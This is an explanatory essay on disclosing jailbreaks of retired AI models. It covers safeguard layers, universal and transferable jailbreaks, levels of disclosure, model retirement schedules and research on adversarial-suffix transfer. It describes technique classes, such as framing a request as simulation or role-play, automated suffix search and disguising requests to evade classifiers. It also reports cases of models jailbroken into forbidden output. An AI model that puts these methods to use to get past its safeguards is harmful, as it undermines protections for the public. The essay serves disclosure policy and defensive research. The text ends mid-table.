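# Should jailbreak details be disclosed after the affected model is retired?

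## What a jailbreak is and what there is to disclose

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block, such as help with a cyberattack or with making a weapon. Independent researchers, criminals and AI companies all look for jailbreaks. Companies replace their models often, so a researcher may still have unpublished details of a jailbreak when the model it worked on is retired. Publishing them then could still do harm, depending on where else the jailbreak works and how much of it the researcher reveals.

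### How developers guard a model

Developers guard a model in layers because every layer sometimes fails. The innermost layer is training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so every copy of the model includes this defense. An attacker can get past it with a request whose wording or setting leads the model to answer anyway. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the kinds of setting that worked (academic, simulation and operational) but omits the wording. An attacker can also add an adversarial suffix to a request, which is a string found by automated search that makes the model more likely to comply.

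Some developers also run safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in the company's tests. To get past a classifier, an attacker has to disguise the request or the answer so that it looks harmless to the classifier but the main model can still follow it. The disguise often makes the model less capable. Under some jailbreaks, Claude's score on a test of PhD-level science fell from 74% to as little as 32%.

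The remaining layers concern the account. In offline monitoring, the developer reviews past use for patterns of misuse, which may expose a jailbreak that went unnoticed at the time. Access controls limit who can use a model at all. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company released in June 2026 in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners with fewer safeguards. Clever prompting is little use against either layer, because an attacker has to pass for an ordinary or an approved customer.

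Classifiers, monitoring and access controls run on the developer's own service. They do not apply when someone downloads and runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, so the only remaining safeguard is the model's training. The developer also cannot recall the downloaded copy.

So it matters which layer a jailbreak beat, and people argue about it. Days after Fable 5 came out, a security researcher announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic answered that the demonstration had not bypassed the classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Meanwhile, Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for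 everyone. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could do the same things. It classed the jailbreak as minor because the technique had reached only into the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Calling a jailbreak "fixed" usually means that the known technique now fails nearly always, but nobody can promise the same for its variants.

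### Universal jailbreaks and transfer

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests on a given model. Definitions differ on how wide that range must be. In one of its safeguards plans, Anthropic is most concerned about techniques that extract detailed and accurate information for most questions in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* refers to a range of harmful request categories, and reports that the institute's team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Universal jailbreaks are getting harder to find, at least in some areas. The expert effort needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

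A jailbreak transfers if it was found on one model (the source) and also works on another (the target). People often confuse this with universality, which is about whether a jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request on the same model. As an invented example, suppose one company makes a model called Alder and a rival makes one called Birch. A researcher finds a technique that gets Alder to answer 90 out of 100 harmful requests of many kinds, but gets Birch to answer none of them. This is a universal jailbreak of Alder that does not transfer to Birch. If a second technique gets both models to write one particular type of scam letter and nothing else, it transfers but is not universal.

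The transfer rate is the share of jailbreaks working on the source model that also work on the target model. If 50 jailbreaks work on Alder and 10 of those work on Birch, the rate from Alder to Birch is 20%. The rate means little unless we know how many tries each jailbreak got and who or what judged the answers. With ten tries instead of one, or a judge that counts a vague answer as a success, the same 50 jailbreaks could give a much higher rate. The rate in the other direction, from Birch to Alder, may be quite different.

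### Seven levels of detail

"Disclosing a jailbreak" can mean anything from a one-line notice to a file of working prompts. The levels of detail run roughly as follows, each adding to the one before:

1. That a jailbreak existed.
2. Which models it affected, when the finder reported it and when the developer fixed it.
3. How severe it was.
4. The class of technique, such as "simulation framing".
5. The mechanism in detail: what the parts are, how they fit together and why they work.
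6. Working prompts or code.
7. The harmful outputs that the model produced.

Level 3 has no settled scale. Anthropic, with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has drafted one for cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

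A rating on this scale can become outdated. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. It would rate zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Publication raises the rating, because a technique that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A rating from the day of discovery may therefore be too high or too low by the time a model retires. None of the four scores measures how many models the technique works on, which is what a reader would most want to know about a jailbreak of a retired model.

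A skilled reader may be able to rebuild a working prompt (level 6) from a good enough explanation (level 5), so publishing the explanation can amount to publishing the prompt. If a model once wrote accurate instructions for a weapon (level 7), those instructions work just as well after the model is retired, so its retirement is no reason to release them.

Publications vary widely in how much they disclose. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures*, a web page from a company that collects reports of AI flaws, gives a severity rating and a class of technique for the entries it shows. It listed 92 reports as public and 767 as hidden, and offered paying customers early access. *ADVERSA* discloses details up to level 4 and offers fuller material to researchers on request. *JailbreakBench* (Pappas, Tramèr and colleagues, 2024) goes up to level 6, with an open and growing repository of working prompts.

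Software security sorts the same choices into broader categories. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the handling of software flaws since 1988, and its *Disclosure Choices* describes four options. Under no disclosure, everything stays private. Under private disclosure, the vendor tells only its own customers. Limited disclosure, which is about level 4, gives the public enough information to protect itself but withholds demonstration code or other technical details. Full disclosure releases everything, usually including code that exploits the flaw.

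### Coordinated disclosure and the embargo

CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* argues for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected companies first and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay. It cites Carnegie Mellon research that found neither immediate full disclosure nor permanent secrecy best for society. The embargo is the period in which those who know of the flaw keep it from the public so that the companies can prepare a fix. Under CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*, an embargo needs a definite end date, should last from a few days to a few months, and must not be used to postpone publication indefinitely. When it ends, the finder may publish but does not have to. A longer embargo is not automatically safer, since attackers may find the flaw on their own in the meantime, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies point out in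 *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

An embargo is a social agreement that anyone may leave, whereas a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that may have no end date. AI companies have tended to use contracts. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require an NDA in their programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, and that Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has resolved. A researcher who has signed one may therefore be unable to choose whether to disclose a jailbreak when the model is retired.

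### Why retirement seems to settle the matter

A deprecated model is still available to customers, but its developer has announced that it will be withdrawn. A model is retired once its developer stops serving it to customers, whether or not the weights still exist. The nearest equivalent in software is end of life, the point after which a vendor no longer fixes a product. However, people can keep running an end-of-life program for years, while they can't use a retired model that existed only on its developer's servers.

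That difference makes publication look safe. A retired model has no users left to harm and nothing left to fix, so an embargo meant to buy time for a fix no longer has a purpose. The point about users is slightly off, though, because a software flaw mostly endangers the people who run the software, while the person using a jailbreak is often the attacker, and the victims may never have touched the model. Retirement removes the attacker's access to only one model.

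Retiring a model does not remove access to other models that have the same weakness. A successor may share it if the developer uses much the same data and training methods, and so may rivals' models if they are trained on similar text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave already treat jailbreaks that affect several vendors as a practical problem, since an NDA with one company may stop a researcher from warning the next. They also cite research by one of the two that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. An old technique can thus be useful in combination even if it no longer works alone. The same result can also support publication, because one more description of techniques that are already public may add little.

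### The main positions

Some would publish everything, up to level 6, once the model is retired. The strongest reason is that other people can then check the work. Pappas and colleagues complain that many jailbreak studies cannot be reproduced because they withhold their prompts, use closed code or depend on commercial services that keep changing. Retirement makes the last problem worse, because nobody outside the developer can rerun the attack on the original model, and the prompts may be most of the evidence that remains. Supporters of full disclosure in software add that it lets customers see the whole problem and demand action. In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler defends openness about prompt injection, a related attack in which an outsider puts instructions in text that a model reads. One objection is that no patch exists and that hardening a system against even 50,000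 known prompts leaves countless variants. Miessler replies that partial defences still reduce risk, and that defenders build better ones when they know how real attacks work.

Others would publish a summary and keep the working details restricted, whether or not the model has been retired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period, while full prompts and harmful outputs stay confidential. Levels 1 to 4 would then be public and levels 6 and 7 restricted, with level 5 open to argument. *ADVERSA* supports the restriction because exact templates could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". However, outsiders would have to take the finding partly on trust, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher.

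Another option is to decide case by case, by testing whether the jailbreak works on other models. On this view, the retirement date is a poor guide to risk, and the finder should try the jailbreak on models people can use now, from the same developer and from others. If it still works on any of them, the finder reports it as a live flaw and holds back levels 5 and 6. If it fails on all of them, the case for releasing more is much stronger. Testing is better than guessing, but the result covers only the models the finder tried, with a certain number of attempts, on a certain day. The jailbreak might still work on a model released later, and nobody can take back a prompt once it is public.

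## Checking whether the model is really out of use

A finder who wants to publish jailbreak details because the model has been retired should first check that it is no longer available anywhere. Developers sell the same model through several channels and close them on different dates, sometimes more than a year apart. It is easiest to start with the developer's own app and its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model), then check the cloud companies that resell the model. The finder should then check versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), customers with private contracts, and finally any copies of the weights outside the developer's control.

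The finder needs to know the exact version, because one name can cover several. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, dated June and October 2024, and OpenAI is now withdrawing two versions of GPT-4o.

### The developer's own dates

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the status of their models, but labels differ between providers and their definitions can change. Anthropic calls the last stage "retired", and OpenAI calls it "shutdown". A "legacy" model at Anthropic gets no more updates but may have no end date, whereas in *Model lifecycle*, the policy of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the term means that the model is due for retirement. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, new customers could not use deprecated models, but the current definition has no such limit.

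Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks, and the company may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Actual notice can be shorter than promised. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave its API on 14 January 2027, three months later. Anyone who publishes a jailbreak on the day a retirement is announced is therefore publishing it while the model is still in use.

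Some retirement dates are only lower bounds. For each active model, Anthropic gives a date before which it will not retire the model. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was 15 October 2026, and the model was still active in November.

A developer may remove a model from its app and its API at different times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT eleven months before its planned removal from the API, so a headline about a model's "retirement" may apply only to the app.

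The finder can check the API by sending a harmless request to the exact model version. If the request fails, that account can no longer reach the model through the ordinary API. On AWS, a failure may only mean that the account is new, because AWS blocks new customers from a legacy model while existing customers can keep using it.

### Resellers, fine-tuned versions and private contracts

A cloud company may keep offering a model long after its developer retires it. Anthropic's retirement dates cover the platforms that Anthropic runs itself, including one on AWS and one on Google Cloud. They do not cover Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service for renting models, or the Claude models that Google manages, so the same model can have two different retirement dates at one cloud company.

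AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists the end dates for models added to Bedrock before September 2026. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, publishes separate dates for fine-tuned versions. The table compares some of these dates with the developers' own, as of November 2026.

| Model | Developer closes its API | Another company's end date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 (AWS, Canada) |
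| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 (AWS, United States) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 (AWS, 31 regions) |
| GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 (Microsoft, fine-tuned versions) |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 (Microsoft, fine-tuned versions) |

Claude 3 Sonnet remained available from a reseller the longest after its developer retired it, for 16 months, though by the end customers could use it only through one Canadian region. A reseller may also stop offering a model before its developer does. Microsoft set 1 October 2026 as the end date for one version of GPT-4o on its US government cloud, more than three months before OpenAI's own date. There is no general rule, so the finder has to check each reseller and, at AWS, each region.

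Access narrows as a model nears retirement. On Amazon Bedrock, existing customers may lose access to a legacy model if they don't use it for 15 days, and its price may rise in the last months. Fewer people could then use a published jailbreak, but an attacker may already be a customer.

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the base model. Microsoft first stops customers from training new versions and later stops running the existing ones, which is why its dates are later. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so a jailbreak of the base model may work better or worse on a fine-tuned version, or not at all. The finder can rarely test this because those versions belong to other customers.

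Private contracts are the hardest to check. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's provider after end of life. The public schedules do not show who has such a deal, so the finder has to ask the developer. An attacker is unlikely to hold one of these contracts, but a customer who does may be using the model in a chatbot that is open to anyone.

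### Why a retired model can come back

A retired model usually still exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can make them available again. The main obstacle to doing so is that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number served. More old models may return if serving them becomes cheaper.

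A retired model may still be available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the model's retirement date as 5 January 2026, but says that every paying user of the Claude app can still choose it. Others can request access through the API, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, but a finder who relied on the word "retired" would have assumed Opus 3 was out of use when anyone could still use it by paying for a subscription.

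OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after some paying subscribers asked for more time and said they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. A finder who published jailbreak details because of that withdrawal would have exposed a model that soon came back. OpenAI (2026) retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. According to OpenAI, business, enterprise and education customers kept it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. API access will end in January 2027 and Microsoft's fine-tuned versions will be retired in March, more than 19 months after the first withdrawal.

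Even so, a model in storage is much less exposed than one still offered to customers. The developer decides whether to bring it back, and can first train a classifier to block any known jailbreak. The chance that the model will return is therefore a good reason to tell the developer about a jailbreak before publishing it, but a weak reason to keep it secret permanently.

### Why an open-weight model never retires

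With an open-weight model, the developer has no such control. Anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep running the model, pass it on or rent it out, and releasing a safer version does not replace those copies. When a cloud provider retires an open-weight model, it ends only its own hosting. AWS, for example, removed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from Bedrock in July 2026 and has scheduled DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral 7B to follow on 30 March 2027.

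The finder should also look for models derived from the retired one. People fine-tune open-weight models and release the results under new names, so a jailbreak of the original may work on a product that does not mention the original. A retired closed model can also come back into use if its developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them.

Open-weight models have no retirement date to wait for. Keeping a jailbreak secret also offers less protection, because a capable attacker who has the weights can train the refusals out of the model without any jailbreak. Disclosure may be a larger worry for closed models on which the same jailbreak works.

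### Older Claude models in August 2026

In August 2026, journalists reported that several older Claude models would write sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. According to Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 complied with all ten direct requests. An independent researcher in the United Kingdom had also developed a role-play technique that works over several exchanges, and it succeeded in five tests. In a differently designed scenario, the model refused at first but complied once the tester applied the technique. Newer models, from version 4.7 to Opus 5, resisted it.

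Customers could still easily get the older models. Anthropic offered Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 through its API, and two of the three were also available on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Begeek took usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Opus 4.6 received about 1.17 million requests through OpenRouter on one day in August, and Haiku 4.5 received 5 million on its busiest day that month. Total use must have been higher, since OpenRouter is only one way to reach these models.

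The researcher had reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, and by email to its user safety team, but apparently received only automatic replies. The researcher worried most about children and teenagers. Anthropic requires users to be 18, but in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. A new Colorado law requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages and to prevent sexually explicit output to users they know are minors. An easy jailbreak could make it harder for a company to argue that it had done what was technically feasible.

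Anthropic said that forbidden content ranges from benign to harmful, and that it may respond to the least serious kinds with closer monitoring alone. It added that sexual or romantic uses make up less than 0.1% of conversations.

The tests were few, and Begeek doesn't say how many were run on the newer models, so its claim that they "resisted" could rest on a handful of attempts. Larger tests across versions give firmer evidence. Still, the case shows that a weakness can disappear from a developer's new models long before attackers lose access to the old ones. A finder who tested only the latest Claude in August would have concluded that the technique no longer worked. Anthropic has committed to keeping Opus 4.6 available until at least 5 February 2027, and AWS had not given notice of its retirement by early November. If AWS gives its usual six months' notice, Opus 4.6 will stay on Bedrock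 until at least May.

Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 and released Opus 4.6 a month later. If the technique works on both, as Begeek's account implies, anyone who published it when Opus 3 was retired would have given attackers a jailbreak that worked on Anthropic's next flagship model. Anthropic has also kept Opus 3 available to subscribers, so anyone who waits for every affected model to disappear may wait indefinitely. Waiting that long might be justified for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, but it is harder to justify for one that produces erotica.

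### What can outlive the model

Anthropic also argued that the episode did not prove that similar weaknesses exist in more dangerous areas, such as biology and cyberattacks. This is plausible where the company relies on more than the model's own refusals. In SecurityWeek's account of the disputed jailbreak, Anthropic said it did so for Fable 5.

However, a classifier is separate from the model, so the developer can reuse it with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A technique that hides a biological request from those safeguards on Fable 5 might therefore also work on Opus 5.5, even after Fable 5 is retired. The attacker would still have to get a useful answer from Opus 5.5, which was trained differently.

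A safeguard's design can carry over to a new model even if the developer trains a new classifier. For example, Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as something the policy permits may also get past a new classifier that enforces the same policy. The details can still differ, though. Anthropic temporarily widened the safety margin on Opus 5.5, which may stop some older techniques.

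Reused training data is harder to trace. Outsiders can rarely see which refusal examples a developer kept from the old model, so they have to test the new model.

A newer model can be less strict than its predecessor. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards applied to customers' requests, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

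It therefore helps to know which layer the jailbreak got past. Suppose the maker of Alder, the invented model from earlier, replaces it with Alder 2 and keeps the same classifier. A technique that only got past Alder's training may well fail on Alder 2, but one that got past the classifier will probably still get past it.

### A checklist

1. **Has the developer retired the exact version?** If it is only deprecated or "legacy", the jailbreak is a live flaw. The finder should report it and hold back the detailed mechanism and the working prompts.
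2. **Can anyone still use it through the developer's app or API, including by request?** If so, it counts as live whatever the label.
3. **Does a cloud company still offer it in any region?** The latest end date is the one that matters, even if it falls months after the developer's.
4. **Do fine-tuned versions still run?** If so, the finder should wait for their end date too, or ask the host whether the jailbreak works on them.
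5. **Could private customers still have it?** Only the developer is likely to know. If it confirms that they do, it needs time to warn them before the details come out.
6. **Are the weights public?** If so, the model will never be out of use, and the decision has to rest on how much harm the jailbreak could do and what else it works on.
7. **Does a current model share the classifier, policy or training that the jailbreak beat?** If the answer is yes or unknown, the finder should test current models before releasing anything that would help someone rebuild the attack.

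## How often jailbreaks transfer between models and vendors

A finder can rarely test a jailbreak on every current model, so it would help to know how often jailbreaks transfer in general. Published rates range from 0% between some models to 96% between others. Some of that variation reflects real differences between jailbreaks and between models, but much of it comes from what the researchers chose to count.

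### What the transfer rate counts

As a formula, the transfer rate is:

transfer rate = jailbreaks that work on both models ÷ jailbreaks that work on the source

Researchers often report a different quantity under a similar name. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research that includes its own experiments, reports the share of prompts a technique produced for the source that also work on the target. The total includes prompts that failed on the source. *SoK* also reports a "transfer ratio", which is that share divided by the technique's success rate on the source.

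In the earlier invented example, 50 jailbreaks worked on Alder and 10 of those worked on Birch. Suppose the 50 came from a batch of 200 prompts, each prompt got one try on Birch, and 5 of the 150 that failed on Alder worked there too. The same jailbreaks can then produce any of these results:

| What the researcher reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate, one try each | 10 of 50 | 20% |
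| Share of all prompts that work on Birch | 15 of 200 | 7.5% |
| Transfer ratio | 7.5% ÷ 25% | 0.30 |
| Transfer rate, ten tries each | 10 to about 45 of 50 | 20% to 89% |
| Transfer rate after rewording the failures | 25 of 50 | 50% |

The ten-try figure is a range because a model's answers vary between tries. If the 10 successful prompts work every time and the other 40 never do, the share stays at 20% after ten tries. If each of the 50 has a 20% chance per try, the expected share that works at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A single-try test cannot distinguish these cases. Attackers can usually try again, so a low single-try rate is weak evidence that a jailbreak is harmless.

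The last row assumes that the researcher rewords the 40 failures to suit Birch and gets 15 of them to work. The result then measures how well the technique transfers more than how well the exact prompts do. This number is often more relevant to the decision to publish, since an attacker who reads a prompt can reword it too.

Measured transfer rates also depend on the judge used to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that weaker judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Studies that rely on such judges tend to overestimate transfer.

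### The first universal suffixes

Much of the research on transfer follows from a 2023 study of adversarial suffixes, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Zou, Wang and colleagues searched for suffixes on two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, open-weight chatbots whose internal workings they could inspect. They then tried the same suffixes on commercial models that they could reach only by sending text.

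The researchers tested 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the search. They counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Target | No suffix | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

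For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the paper's text gives 87.9% and 53.6%, slightly higher than the figures in its table. The best-known results come from the table's last column, in which an attacker gets four chances at each request. With a single suffix, every commercial model in the table complied with fewer than half of the requests. PaLM 2 was also at a disadvantage because the researchers collected eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

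Strictly, these are success rates on the target model, since they include any requests that failed on the source model. Excluding those requests would probably change the rates little, because a similar suffix worked on 98% of new requests on the smaller Vicuna.

One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, and nearly all of them then worked. When a suffix fails on a new model, briefly rewording the request may therefore be enough to make it work, at least if the model is as weakly guarded as GPT-3.5 was.

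Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was an unusually easy target because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. A suffix that worked on Vicuna had in effect been found on an imitation of GPT-3.5. The source models included no such imitation of Claude 2, and its chat interface appeared to screen requests before they reached the model. The 2.1% success rate against Claude 2 may therefore reflect the filter as much as the model.

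Before publishing, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They then released the method and code, but left the full suffixes and the most dangerous parts of the models' answers out of the paper. They argued that the method was simple, resembled earlier published work and would have occurred to any determined team. They thought the added harm would be small at first because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, but expected the risk to grow as people let AI systems act on their own. They expected the paper's examples to stop working once the companies knew of them, but were unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

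This history shows why a finder should decide separately whether to disclose a suffix and the method that produced it. An old suffix may work only on the model it was developed on, but an attacker who has the method can search for new suffixes on any open-weight model, even if the old one no longer works. A model's retirement may be a reason to release the suffix, but it has almost no bearing on whether to release the method.

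### Weaker transfer in later tests

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of open-weight models. In the title, "triggers" are adversarial suffixes, and "universal" means that they transfer between models. The team produced three suffixes from each of three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and tested them on 13 models.

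Meade and colleagues also measured success more strictly. They used a separate AI model to judge whether each answer was harmful, instead of checking for typical refusal phrases. Because a model may answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak, they subtracted the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it. A suffix that raises success from 8% to 29% therefore scores 21 points.

The suffixes worked on some of the 13 models and failed on others, and the clearest divide was in how developers had trained the models to refuse. Google, Meta and the team behind Starling had used preference training on their six models, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other models had learned mostly by imitating example answers. The suffixes had no effect on average on three of the six preference-trained models. They worked on several of the imitation-trained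 models, although OpenChat resisted them.

Suffixes did not reliably transfer between closely related models either. Those found on the smaller version of Llama 2 failed on the larger one, and vice versa. This was partly because even suffixes found directly on the larger model raised the attack success rate on that model by only four points on average.

These results contradict the earlier ones less sharply than the title suggests. Meade and colleagues also got suffixes to transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They warned that OpenAI might have patched its models in the meantime, and that outsiders cannot see which filters surround a commercial model. They claimed only that this method doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), describes the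 suffixes as "not consistently transferable", which fits the evidence better than the original title.

In both studies, transfer was strongest where the target resembled the source or had weak safety training. A finder whose suffix worked on a retired model therefore cannot assume that it will work on the successor, even one with nearly the same name, or that it will fail on an unrelated company's model.

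### What makes a suffix transfer

By 2025, researchers were looking inside models to explain these patterns. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives the model's "refusal direction". Earlier experiments had shown that adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

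*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to study 10,000 suffixes on each of four open-weight models. A suffix was more likely to work on a new request if the request alone triggered the refusal direction only weakly, and if the suffix pushed the activations far in the opposite direction. Movement perpendicular to the refusal direction mattered less, and its effect varied by model.

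Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix found for one would work on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were found for but worked on others. A finder who has tried a suffix on only one request therefore knows little about the range of harm it could enable.

Most of this analysis concerns different requests to the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 with Qwen 2.5, which has weaker safety training. Suffixes found on Llama worked better on Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen did on Llama. One pair of small models is limited evidence, but Xu and colleagues found something similar with other kinds of jailbreak. Several techniques had a transfer ratio above 1, meaning they succeeded more often on the target model than on the source. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source is the stricter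 model.

### Strong jailbreaks and similar models

Angell and colleagues ran a much larger test of transfer between models, which included many kinds of jailbreak besides suffixes. They compared all 380 pairings of source and target among 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, or about two million answers in total.

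An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). A jailbreak's strength is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, for example, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. Strength measures how reliably the jailbreak works, while success is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

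The researchers also measured how similar the models' internal representations were. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which other prompts the model represented most similarly. Two models counted as similar if they produced largely the same groupings. Using harmless prompts kept the measure from simply detecting that two models refuse the same things.

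A jailbreak's strength on the source model helped predict whether it would succeed on the target model, and the prediction tended to be better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair produced poor predictions. Some dissimilar pairs also produced good ones, so low similarity does not guarantee that a jailbreak will not transfer. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

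This result measures how well strength separates the jailbreaks that will transfer from those that won't, not how often jailbreaks transfer. Two models could score highly even if only a small share of jailbreaks transferred between them, as long as those were the strongest.

This correlation could have another cause, such as developers copying one another's safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests, without using any of its answers to harmful ones. The models became more similar, with one pair's score rising from 0.28 to 0.42 out of 1, and jailbreaks found on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is good evidence that similarity itself helps jailbreaks transfer, and it supports Zou and colleagues'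 suspicion about Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

The finding is a reason for caution about successor models. A developer that reuses training data, or trains a new model partly on an old one's answers, is likely to end up with two similar models. Outsiders can't measure how similar closed models are, but they can test a jailbreak's strength before the affected model is retired. A finder who ran the jailbreak ten times and recorded how often and how fully it worked has useful evidence about the risk of transfer.

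However, the study covers only defences inside the model. It tested open-weight models in single exchanges, with no safety classifier in front of them. Similar main models may have quite different classifiers, and dissimilar models may share one, as some recent Claude models do. Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers because a developer can upgrade them without changing how the main model represents text.

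### Why plain-language techniques tend to travel better

An adversarial suffix often looks like nonsense because automated search selects it for its effect on one model's internal numbers, whether or not the words mean anything. Another model has different numbers and may split the text into different pieces, so the effect can easily disappear.

A plain-language technique relies on the meaning of the prompt. It might present a harmful request as part of a story, a research project or an appeal for help. Any capable model has to understand such framings to be useful, and most developers train their models to follow instructions and stay in context, so the technique can exploit these features in every model. A person can also adapt a framing to a new model in minutes, while adapting an adversarial suffix usually requires another search.

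The difference isn't absolute. Zou and colleagues noticed that some of their suffixes contained readable phrases related to the attack's goal, and thought this was more common in suffixes found using several requests and models. Searching for a suffix that works across all of them may favor meaningful text.

In the broadest recent comparison, Xu and colleagues produced prompts with 13 techniques on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them on three open-weight targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The table shows results for seven of the techniques, averaged across the models.

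| Kind of technique | Prompts that worked on the target | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search combined with a written prompt | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| Persuasion | 35.8% | 0.90 |
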